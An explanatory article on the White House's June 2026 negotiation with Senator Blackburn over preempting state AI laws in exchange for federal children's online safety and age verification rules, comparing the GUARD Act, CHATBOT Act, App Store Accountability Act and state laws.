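# The federal age verification requirement in the White House's June 2026 offer on state AI laws

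## What the White House offered in June 2026

In June 2026 the White House negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, over a package of technology bills. The package would have overridden some state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). In exchange, Congress would have enacted federal rules on children's safety online, on digital replicas (AI-made copies of a person's voice or likeness) and on what Blackburn's spokesperson called "age verification requirements". The spokesperson did not specify which bill or what kind of website that last phrase referred to, or how anyone's age would be checked. Searches found no published text of the package, though one may exist. What the requirement would have demanded therefore has to be inferred from the bills that people close to the talks named as parts of the deal or wanted added to it.

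### What preemption is, and why the administration wanted it

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that contradicts it, and Congress can go further and bar states from regulating a whole topic. How much state law a federal law displaces depends largely on how Congress words the preemption clause. Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, a policy group, described the usual options in an opinion piece, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026). A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. Conflict preemption removes only the state laws that directly interfere with the federal one. Field preemption bars states from regulating the subject almost entirely, and Congress has traditionally reserved it for heavily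 regulated matters such as airline safety.

Blackburn's office described subject-matter preemption, which doesn't fit neatly under any of those labels. Under it, states cannot legislate on the topics that the federal law covers, even where a company could obey both sets of rules. Suppose Congress required app stores to check users' ages, and a state also required them to show a warning on every download page. A store can do both, so the state's rule would probably survive conflict preemption. It might well be preempted under subject-matter preemption, depending on how broadly a court read the subject.

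The administration wanted preemption so that AI rules would be uniform across the country. By the spring of 2026, Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had passed laws setting some rules for AI across the private sector, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Technology companies say they would rather follow one set of federal rules than different rules in different states. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors preemption, argued in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) that it would prevent fragmented regulation and help the country compete in AI.

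In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November, and by December people familiar with the latest proposal were calling it "a long shot", according to GigaLaw's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* (2025). On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that directed agencies to challenge state AI rules, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, and told two of his advisers to prepare a recommendation for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress to pass a statute.

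The White House also needed Blackburn's support. In 2025 she had negotiated a shorter and narrower moratorium, then withdrawn her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. She argued at the time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections like the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill she sponsors. In June, the White House more or less turned that objection into an offer of federal kids' safety rules in exchange for preempting state AI laws.

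In March 2026, the administration and House Republican leaders were already hoping to attach preemption of state AI laws to a set of children's safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026), which cited the Washington Post.

### The report and the meetings of June 8

The talks became public on Monday, June 8, when the news site Axios published *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. Axios reported that the White House was negotiating preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for supporting technology bills that members of Congress wanted. A spokesperson for Blackburn confirmed that the senator was "spearheading the negotiation with the White House to finalize legislative text". The spokesperson said the package would protect "kids, creators, and communities" through the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES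 Act (a bill on unauthorized digital replicas) and "age verification requirements". The spokesperson added that it would not amount to "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". A White House official commented only on engaging "across government and industry".

On the same day, White House officials met representatives of four advocacy groups: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. The officials included Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, along with staff who work for the chief of staff and the first lady. Officials met separately with technology companies, including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, to find out whether they would accept children's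 safety rules alongside preemption. These details come from Politico's *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), which relied mostly on anonymous sources.

One attendee, Jon Schweppe, a senior adviser at the American Principles Project, spoke under his own name. He told Politico that the White House understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption". He said the officials had presented their proposal as a baseline, open to additions, and wanted something that could win the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. The advocates asked them to add the GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of AI chatbots. Schweppe thought the officials were receptive.

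### The five points

The most detailed account of what the officials proposed appeared nine days later in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported from unnamed sources that the officials had put five points to the advocates:

- Point 1 concerned the Kids Online Safety Act.
- Points 2 and 3 concerned preemption of state AI laws.
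- Points 4 and 5 concerned app store accountability and app developers.

The preemption points had two parts, according to the same sources. The first covered state laws that conflict with KOSA or with the App Store Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Mike Lee of Utah that would make app stores and developers verify users' ages. The second would have displaced state children's safety laws more broadly, including the states' own versions of the GUARD Act and all state protections on social media, such as age verification and parental consent.

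Under the offer, Congress would have created a federal age verification requirement at the app store, and states would have lost the age checks they had imposed on social media. The five points would also have removed state chatbot laws without replacing them with a federal rule, which partly explains why the advocates pressed for the GUARD Act.

This evidence is secondhand, comes from people who had reasons to worry about preemption, and was reported by one outlet. But Schweppe told Politico much the same thing on the record, saying the advocates felt the proposal would override most of the child safety rules that states had written for technology companies. That breadth is surprising given the administration's earlier statements. The December executive order had made an exception for state child safety laws, and the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations said states should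 keep their traditional powers to protect children, as Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* pointed out.

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, described the plan more narrowly, telling Politico that it would stop states only from making laws on "the same subject matter" as the package. Under that wording, states could arguably still pass laws on chatbots if the package didn't cover them. Either the officials and the senator wanted different things in the second week of June, or the proposal was still changing.

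### What is on record and what is inference

The White House did not publicly adopt any of this. An official told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional" and that "Nothing was agreed to", and said the White House had no position on the proposals discussed. Mitchell got the same answer. Biometric Update relayed reports that the offices represented at the meeting had expressed support for KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act, so officials were probably more supportive in private than in public. Two weeks later Blackburn thanked the White House for having "signaled its support for the duty of care", the central provision of the Senate's KOSA, in a statement that appeared in Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), though this was her account of the administration's view. Calling the package a White House "offer" fairly describes the negotiation, but that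 description relies on accounts from Blackburn's side and from the people the officials briefed.

The phrase "age verification requirements" also comes from Blackburn's office. Cook named KOSA and the NO FAKES Act but no third bill. Most accounts list the App Store Accountability Act as part of the package. That detail comes from the unnamed people who described the meeting to Politico and from two other unnamed sources who told Mitchell that the package would include it.

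Most readers have taken Cook's phrase to mean that bill. They may well be right, since two of the five points dealt with app stores and developers. Thayer, working from public reporting, also described a compromise built around KOSA and age verification through app stores. But Cook might have left the bill unnamed because nobody had settled which bill to use. Advocates were then asking for two more bills with age checks, the GUARD Act and the SCREEN Act, which covers pornography sites.

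Cook's remark about finalizing a text suggests that a draft existed in June. Mitchell wrote on June 17 that Blackburn would introduce a bill soon. The same day, Loesel (2026) wrote in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, a critical commentary from the James Madison Institute, that the public still did not know the substantive details, above all how far preemption would reach. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November senators still hoped to pass such legislation through the annual defense bill.

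Two other drafts could be mistaken for the missing text. Blackburn released a long discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026, and her office was still gathering endorsements for it in April (*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026). It shares some aims with the June package but predates the talks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It is unclear whether that bill drew on the June negotiation.

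### The three-year term belongs to another bill

Axios reported that a House draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would block state AI laws for three years. Some coverage attributed the three-year term to the White House's June package instead. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* did so in its opening lines and credited Axios for the news. Axios had mentioned the bill in its article on the package because the White House talks suggested that the bill was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy.

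The mistake appears to come from an Axios sentence that listed three features of the Obernolte-Trahan bill: the three-year preemption, a formal legal basis for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a duty on certain developers to address risks before releasing models. The Next Web attributed all three to Blackburn's package. It also described the package's third element as a "federal age verification mandate" that would require identity checks for online services, which is much more definite than anything Cook said.

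The two proposals differ in which state laws they would preempt. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, four days before the Axios report. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on how people use or deploy one. For example, it would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A state law that requires a chatbot company to check its users' ages seems to regulate deployment, so it would presumably remain in force.

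Blackburn's package would preempt state laws on the topics it covers, including children's safety, and her office mentioned no expiry date. A parent or state legislator who believed the three-year version would expect the state to regain its powers around 2029, but nothing Blackburn's office said in June supports that.

### Ways of checking age, and the services at issue

"Age verification" in political talk can mean almost any check on a user's age. The technical vocabulary is more exact. Age assurance is the general term for establishing how old a user is, or which age band the user falls into, and it takes several forms:

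- **Self-declaration** relies on the user's word, as when someone types a birth date to enter a brewery's website.
- **Age verification**, in the strict sense, relies on evidence such as an identity document, a bank record or a digital credential. Photographing a driver's license to open an account is the familiar case.
- **Age estimation** infers a likely age from a face, a voice or a person's behavior on a service. A user might take a selfie and let software guess.
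- **Parental attestation** accepts a parent's statement, such as the birth date a mother enters when she sets up her son's tablet.

An age signal passes on the result of such a check. A phone's app store might send a game the player's age range, such as 13 to 15, without sharing a name or birth date. The signal can be no more reliable than the check behind it, which might be a passport scan or just a birth date entered by the user, which a child could make up.

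The choice among these methods decides how much a law asks of ordinary users, adults included, and Cook's phrase left it open. It also left open where the check would happen. The candidate bills cover four kinds of service, and they entered the June talks by different routes:

| Service | Candidate bill | Its place in the June talks |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | GUARD Act | Advocates asked the White House to add it |
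| App stores | App Store Accountability Act | White House officials raised it with advocates; unnamed sources placed it in the package |
| Pornography sites | SCREEN Act | Advocates wanted it added |
| Social media | Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Blackburn's spokesperson named it on the record |

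## Age checks for AI chatbots

The White House had already asked Congress for an age check on AI products eleven weeks before the June talks became public. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of legislative recommendations released on March 20, called for age checks on AI products that are "likely to be accessed by minors". Companies would have to use commercially reasonable methods that protect privacy, "such as parental attestation". The framework did not recommend age checks for app stores, pornography sites or social media.

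Parental attestation is a light check that works only when a parent sets up the account. A 15-year-old can avoid it by signing up alone with a false birth date, and adults can't use it to prove their own age. The words "such as" leave Congress free to choose a stricter method, but a separate warning against "open-ended liability" suggests that the administration wanted modest duties. The administration also asked for parental controls and for features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It did not ask Congress to bar minors from any AI product.

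In *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP took the phrase "likely to be accessed by minors" as a sign that the administration was open to a knowledge standard, the rule for when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. That may read too much into the phrase, because it describes a service's likely audience, while a knowledge standard usually concerns what a company knows about a particular user.

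### Proof of age for every chatbot user

Two days before the White House published its list, Blackburn released a draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which was nearly 300 pages long according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). A source told Axios that she had been working on it with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026). The two documents differ widely on age checks. Title V of Blackburn's draft reproduces, almost word for word, the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025 with Blackburn among the cosponsors. It would require everyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot to prove their age.

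The original text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) defines an AI chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and produces responses its developer has not fully scripted. It exempts a service that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. An airline's booking bot would probably be exempt, but a customer service bot that runs on a general model and will write a poem on request might not be.

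An "AI companion" is a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and that its maker designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The original bill requires age checks for everyone who uses a chatbot but bars minors only from companions.

The duties would begin 180 days after enactment. Everyone would need an account to use a chatbot, and companies would have to freeze all existing accounts on the first day. To unfreeze an account, its user would have to supply age data that the company could verify. New users would go through the same check when they signed up, and companies would have to review verified accounts periodically.

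Companies could check age with a government ID or any other commercially reasonable method that can "reliably and accurately" tell whether a user is an adult and keep minors away from AI companions. That probably allows face-based age estimation, if it is accurate enough. Ticking a box or typing a birth date would not be enough. Nor could a company assume that a user is an adult because they share an internet address or device with one, as when a boy uses his father's laptop. One clause would have subjected each user to every verification method the company used. Read literally, it would have required a company that offered a choice between an ID and a face scan to demand both.

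The bill would let companies collect only the minimum evidence they need, require them to encrypt it in transit, and bar them from selling or sharing it. They could keep it only as long as reasonably necessary to verify age "or maintain compliance" with the law. That last phrase sets no deadline, and a company that expects to review accounts periodically or defend itself in court might argue for keeping records a long time.

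The US Attorney General could seek up to $100,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could ask courts for orders to stop violations. The bill also creates two crimes, each with fines up to $100,000, for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that risk drawing minors into sexual conduct or that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

Blackburn's public description of her draft includes little of this. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office's announcement, covers all of Title V in one line about "requirements for companies providing AI chatbot and companion services to protect kids". Her office's section-by-section summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act repeats the line, and neither document mentions age verification.

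### Section 417 and the meaning of Blackburn's phrase

The same draft is less strict about age checks for other services. Its Kids Online Safety Act provisions, which cover social media, expressly do not require platforms to verify age. For phones and computers, Section 417 orders only a study. The Secretary of Commerce, working with the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would examine how a device or operating system could verify its user's age. The study would cover accuracy, privacy, access for people with disabilities, and the risk that the cost would keep small companies out of the market. It would also cover whether existing devices would need new hardware or software. The agencies would report to Congress within a year.

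Blackburn's March draft required age checks for chatbots and a study on devices. The "age verification requirements" that her spokesperson mentioned in June could plausibly have been the draft's chatbot title, since the other two items the spokesperson named, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, are both titles of that draft.

But on June 8 advocates asked the White House to add the GUARD Act, which they are unlikely to have done if it was already in the package. The phrase therefore still more likely refers to the App Store Accountability Act. If so, Blackburn went from studying age checks on devices to negotiating an app store mandate in under three months.

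### The narrower GUARD Act of May 2026

On May 11 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, reported a complete replacement for the text of the Senate's GUARD Act, so by June the bill was different from the version Blackburn had copied. The committee's vote was unanimous, according to *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an advocacy page that supports the bill.

The replacement text requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. Its new definition of a companion has two steps. The chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of the following:

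- express persistent affection or attachment toward the user, or engage in exchanges that involve the user's emotional disclosures;
- present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

The freeze, the check at sign-up and the ban on minors would still apply to companions. Companies would now have to verify accounts again periodically, instead of "reviewing" them as in the original. Every chatbot, companion or not, would still have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is an AI. The committee dropped the reminder every 30 minutes and the clause that would have required each user to go through every verification method.

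The standard of proof fell to "reasonable certainty", and the list of acceptable evidence grew. A company could rely on a verified ID or on age information from the user's bank, credit card, app store or operating system account. The account information would count only if it came from an ID that the user had shown to the account provider. As before, a company could also use any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether the user is an adult.

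The app store route would connect the GUARD Act, the Senate's main chatbot bill, to the other half of the June talks, since a companion app could check with the store instead of asking for a driver's license itself. But parental attestation, the White House's one example of a suitable method, probably would not satisfy the bill. A birth date that a parent typed into a tablet would not meet the ID condition. It is also unlikely to qualify under the catch-all, because a parent's statement that a child is 13 does not establish that some other user is an adult.

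The committee narrowed the bill's scope but raised the maximum penalties to $250,000 for both civil violations and crimes. It also extended the data limits to outside verification firms and banned the use of firms with close ties to countries such as China and Russia.

Both versions of the bill would set a federal minimum, leaving in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well. Including the bill unchanged in the June package would have conflicted with the preemption that the White House wanted in return.

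H.R. 8623, the House's GUARD Act, still uses the original definitions of a covered company and of acceptable verification. The advocacy page describes "verifiable age checks before access to AI chatbots", which fits the original text but not the version that the Judiciary Committee approved.

### Parental consent under the CHATBOT Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, took a different approach with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and two other senators. Their bill gives parents the decision. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, divides minors at 13:

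- **Under 13**, a child could use a chatbot only through a family account.
- **From 13 to 17**, a teenager could open an account only after the company had notified a parent and obtained verifiable consent. The parent could choose a family account. Otherwise the company would fix the settings at their most protective level.

A family account would let a parent cap the child's time, turn off notifications and purchases, and limit how long the chatbot stores what the child tells it. The parent could also read a full record of the child's conversations. That record may be the main attraction for a worried parent, but a teenager with a question she can't ask at home might use a search engine instead.

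In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote. According to Cruz's summary in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, it kept the family accounts and parental consent. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thinking. They would have to refer a suicidal child to crisis resources and notify the parents if there is a family account.

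Under the bill as introduced, a company's duties apply only when it knows that a user is a child or teen, so without an age check they depend on what the company learns in other ways. Knowing includes "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which regulators would judge by what a reasonable person would have concluded. A user who mentions ninth grade and brings biology homework every evening has given the company strong evidence of her age. The company would have no duties under the bill toward a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 and asks for recipes, because nothing he has said suggests his real age.

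The April text states that it does not require companies to verify age or to collect age data beyond what they already gather. Its consent process does not require a government ID from a teenager or a parent. The sponsors' summaries of the August version do not mention an age check.

The free-market Reason Foundation argued in *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that age verification would nonetheless become "a precondition for access", because a company can't apply different rules to minors until it knows who they are. This overstates what the April text requires, but it is more persuasive as a prediction, since a company that fears an FTC case has a reason to check ages. The company might not need IDs, though, because estimating age from behavior would identify many of the users whom a reasonable person would recognize as young.

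The knowledge standard also gives companies a reason not to estimate their users' ages, because doing so gives them knowledge that triggers duties a competitor could try to avoid by not checking. The bill limits this incentive by counting implied knowledge, but proving what a company should have known is harder than reading its age estimates.

The CHATBOT Act applies only to services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. That includes a dedicated companion app but might not include a chatbot inside a social network, which the GUARD Act would cover if it behaved as a companion. The two approaches share some supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the CHATBOT Act's backers, both of which attended the White House meeting in June.

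At the same session, the committee approved the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Cruz, it would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep and use what a minor tells it. It too therefore depends on some way of telling which users are minors.

### An assistant and a companion app

To see the differences, suppose an adult and a 15-year-old both want to use two products. One is a general-purpose assistant that drafts letters and explains algebra. The other is a companion app whose character remembers the user's day and says it missed him.

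| Proposal | Assistant: adult | Assistant: 15-year-old | Companion app: adult | Companion app: 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations | Method left open | A parent's statement could suffice | Method left open | A parent's statement could suffice |
| GUARD Act as introduced, and Blackburn's draft | Account and proof of age | Account and age check, then access | Account and proof of age | Barred |
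| GUARD Act, May 2026 version | No check | No check | Account and proof of adulthood | Barred |
| CHATBOT Act | No check required | Parent's consent, if the company knows the user's age | No check required | Parent's consent, if the company knows the user's age |

The GUARD Act entries for the assistant assume that it does not count as a companion, which is open to dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the bill's original definition of a companion would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT". EFF pointed out that plaintiffs were already accusing conversational tools of manipulating users' emotions. If a court decided that the assistant was a companion, the 15-year-old would lose access to it too, including for help with algebra.

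The May version makes that less likely, because an assistant would have to simulate a relationship or emotional interaction to meet the definition. But the definition includes exchanges involving "emotional disclosures", and many assistants remember past conversations and respond warmly when a user describes a breakup. A cautious company might verify everyone, or make its assistant less warm toward users who haven't proved they are adults. The bill doesn't settle whether one companion-like mode makes the whole product a companion.

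The original text creates another problem for the 15-year-old. He is allowed to use the assistant, but his account stays frozen until he supplies verifiable age data, and many 15-year-olds have no driver's license. The bill has no provision letting a company treat anyone who can't prove adulthood as a minor, so he could lose access unless the company accepted a passport, a face scan or something similar.

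The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act differ on whether a parent could let a minor use the companion app. Under the GUARD Act, a mother could not consent to her son's use of the app even if a therapist had recommended it. The CHATBOT Act would let her approve it, although Hawley and his cosponsors consider such an app unfit for anyone under 18.

### What states and companies already do

State chatbot laws resemble the CHATBOT Act more than the GUARD Act. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots and gives operators extra duties toward users they know are minors. Operators must tell those users that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit output. Injured users can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not require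 operators to determine users' ages, so minors whom operators don't know to be minors don't get the extra protections.

New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, avoids the problem by treating all ages alike. Operators must remind every user that the companion is not human and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that add protections for minors and are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It is uncertain how many of these laws would have survived the June package.

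Some companies have gone further than the state laws require. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. Its software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the age the user gave, how old the account is and the times of day the person is active. Users it estimates to be under 18 get a more restricted version. An adult misjudged as a minor can restore full access by taking a selfie for an outside verification company.

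Character.AI, which runs one of the best-known companion services, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. To check ages, it combined its own age model with outside verification tools. Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In late 2025 it described software that flags users who say in a conversation that they are minors, so that the company can review and close their accounts.

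Behavioral prediction fits the CHATBOT Act well because it produces the kind of knowledge that would trigger a company's duties. It fits the GUARD Act poorly because both versions of that bill require a check when a person creates an account, before there is any behavior to analyze. The original bill would require OpenAI to use another method at sign-up for every new American user, while the May version would require this only for anything that counted as a companion. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is closer to what the GUARD Act demands, but the bill would also require proof of age from adults whose age the company did not doubt.

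### Anonymous use by adults

In April 2024 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts. The original GUARD Act would end access without an account to any general-purpose chatbot in the United States. A woman asking about a lump in her breast, or about leaving her husband, would first have to create an account and prove her age. EFF objected in *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* that this would chill speech and that the bill would shut out "adults who cannot prove they are over 18". Adults without a current ID are the obvious example, because other ways of checking age also make mistakes. Any store of identity data can also leak.

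The sponsors answer critics partly in the bill itself. Its findings describe chatbots that groom children or encourage them to harm themselves. They call protecting children from simulated human interaction without accountability "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when deciding whether the government may burden speech. The data limits address the privacy complaint, at least as written. *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable* defends the bill as "a measured, necessary step". The May rewrite also gave critics much of what they wanted, since adults could again ask an assistant about a lump they had found without showing ID.

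EFF still objected, arguing that the definitions remained vague while the penalties had grown. It gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a young child. The parent could still face an age check that relied on sensitive personal or financial information. The child would face a greater obstacle than EFF described, because the bill bars minors from companions even when a parent wants one for them.

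The objection is now much weaker for assistants, provided that courts read the new definition narrowly. It remains strong for companion apps, where adults may disclose more than they would to an assistant and have more reason to want anonymity. Deleting an ID after the check would reduce the privacy risk, but the May text would let a company keep the data for as long as compliance reasonably required. The CHATBOT Act, at least as introduced, would let adults stay anonymous, but it would miss every teenager who lies about his age and gives no other sign of his real age.

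## Age checks at the app store

Under the App Store Accountability Act, Apple and Google would determine a phone user's age and pass the result to the apps that person installs. The bill had at least two versions, and the accounts that place it in the June package do not specify which one.

The U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) is the text that Mike Lee introduced in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3149* (2026) is a rewrite that John James, a Michigan Republican, offered in committee in March 2026. The committee may have changed it further before approving the bill. Both texts follow the same four steps:

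1. When someone opens an account, the store asks for their age and verifies which age category they belong to.
2. If the person is under 18, the store links the account to a parental account, whose holder it has verified as an adult.
3. The store gets the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app, buys one or makes a purchase inside one.
4. The store sends the app's developer a signal with the user's age category and, for a minor, whether a parent has consented. The developer must use that signal to determine the user's age category.

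### What the store would have to check

Both texts require a method that is "commercially available" and "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", but neither names one. An ID check, a credit card check or a face scan would probably qualify. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own, because the store has to verify the age it was given.

The House text does not require stores to collect government IDs. It does require them to accept parental attestation, which the White House gave as an example of a suitable check in March. A mother would prove that she is an adult, open a parental account and state her son's age, and he would not have to prove anything. Most of the proof would therefore have to come from adults, including those without children, because a store can't tell a 40-year-old from a 15-year-old who gives a false birth date until it checks. An adult whose age the store got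 wrong could appeal and get an answer within five days.

Only someone with legal authority over the child counts as a parent. But the store only has to verify that the parental account belongs to an adult, so a 19-year-old cousin could probably pass as the parent.

The two texts differ most on existing accounts. The House text gives stores 18 months from enactment to check the age of everyone who already has an account. The Senate text requires a check only when a person creates an account, so most people who own a smartphone today could avoid it for years.

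The Senate and House texts also cover different stores. The Senate text applies to any app store with more than five million users in the United States. The House text has no minimum size but applies only to a company that owns, controls or licenses both the store and the operating system it runs on. Apple and Google meet both tests, while a large independent store on Android phones might meet only the Senate's. Both texts cover apps for phones and tablets, so they exclude stores that sell only games for PCs or consoles.

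The Senate text's age categories are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. The House text groups ages 13 to 16 together and puts 17-year-olds in a separate category. A developer that set a minimum age of 16 could enforce it with the Senate's signal but not with the House's, which would not distinguish a 13-year-old from a 16-year-old.

### What the developer would have to do

Receiving the signal counts as "actual knowledge" of the user's age category, which has consequences under other laws. For example, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13, but a general-audience service has that duty only if it actually knows the user is a child. A signal that a user is under 13 would give the developer that knowledge.

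The app store bill has few other requirements. A developer may not enforce its terms of service against a minor without verified parental consent, or share the age data with unaffiliated third parties. It must also tell the store about any "significant change" to the app, and the store must then ask for the parent's consent again. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026), that term originated in Utah's 2025 law and spread to later state bills.

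A developer that relies on the store's age signal in good faith, meets its other duties and follows accepted standards for age ratings is not liable under the Act. This protection does not cover suits under other laws. The House text also lets a developer declare its app off limits to minors. The store must then block minors' accounts from downloading it and stop sending the developer age signals.

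The stores get no such protection. The Senate text lets them ask the FTC to certify their policies for a year at a time, but certification gives them no immunity.

The FTC would enforce the law as it enforces its consumer protection rules, which carry penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue in federal court for damages or an order to stop. The Senate text would take effect a year after enactment. The House text would give stores 18 months and developers two years.

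### A chatbot in the store and in the browser

Suppose a 14-year-old named Maya wants the companion app from the earlier example, whose character says it missed her. Under the House text, her mother has already proved her own age and attested to Maya's. When Maya taps the download button, her mother receives a request listing the data the app collects, the data it shares and its privacy measures. The request includes an age rating and a content description only if the app has them, and neither text requires developers to provide either one. Her mother could approve the app without learning that it simulates a relationship.

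If she approves, the developer learns that its new user is a teenager with a parent's consent. The App Store Accountability Act doesn't then require the developer to turn off romantic role-play or respond differently when Maya mentions self-harm. Those duties would have to come from a chatbot law. The GUARD Act would bar Maya from the app altogether. California's SB 243 and the CHATBOT Act depend on the developer knowing her age, which it would learn from the store's signal. But if the June package had displaced state chatbot laws without adding a federal one, the developer would have had a reliable signal of Maya's age and few duties to act on it.

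The signal would not always satisfy the GUARD Act, whose May version allows a store's age information only if it came from an ID. An adult who passed Apple's check with a credit card might have to prove her age again to a companion app.

Six months later, the developer adds a voice mode and updates the app's terms to match. Under the Senate text, Maya's mother would probably have to consent again, because new consent is required when a change to the terms alters the app's functions in a way a reasonable person would consider material. The House text drops that condition. It would require new consent if the change affected the app's age rating or certain data practices, but making the character more persuasive would not be enough by itself.

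If her mother refuses, Maya can still open the chatbot's website in the phone's browser. She downloads nothing, so the store does not ask for consent, and the browser sends the website no age signal. The same is true on a school laptop. The company might still know her age category if she had once signed in through the app and used the same account on the website. If the site works without an account, as ChatGPT does, or if she registers with a new email address, the company would not know her age category.

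The app store checks also have smaller gaps. A parent who approves a social network may also be approving the chatbot inside it. When a child borrows her father's tablet, apps receive his adult age signal. The House text covers preinstalled apps but excludes "core operating system functions", which might include an assistant built into the phone.

### The state laws

Four states have passed their own app store accountability acts, and California has passed a law that puts the duty on operating systems. Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026*, a law firm's survey from June, gives most of the dates:

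| State | Who must check | How, and for which accounts | Main duties in force | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App stores | "Commercially reasonable" verification; Apple checks new accounts only | Since May 28, 2026, when a court lifted the block | Attorney general |
| Utah | App stores | Verification; new and existing accounts | From May 6, 2027 | Private lawsuits only |
| Louisiana | App stores | Verification; new accounts | From July 1, 2027 | Attorney general |
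| Alabama | App stores | Verification; new and existing accounts | From January 1, 2027 | Probably the attorney general |
| California | Operating system providers | The person setting up the device states the user's age | From January 1, 2027 | Attorney general |

Utah's unusual reliance on private suits to enforce its law resulted from litigation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, sued to block the law before it took effect. Utah's legislature then removed the state's power to enforce it, leaving only private suits, and the two sides agreed to dismiss the case. A company that wants to block a law in advance usually sues the official who would enforce it, so CCIA had little to gain from continuing once Utah had no such official.

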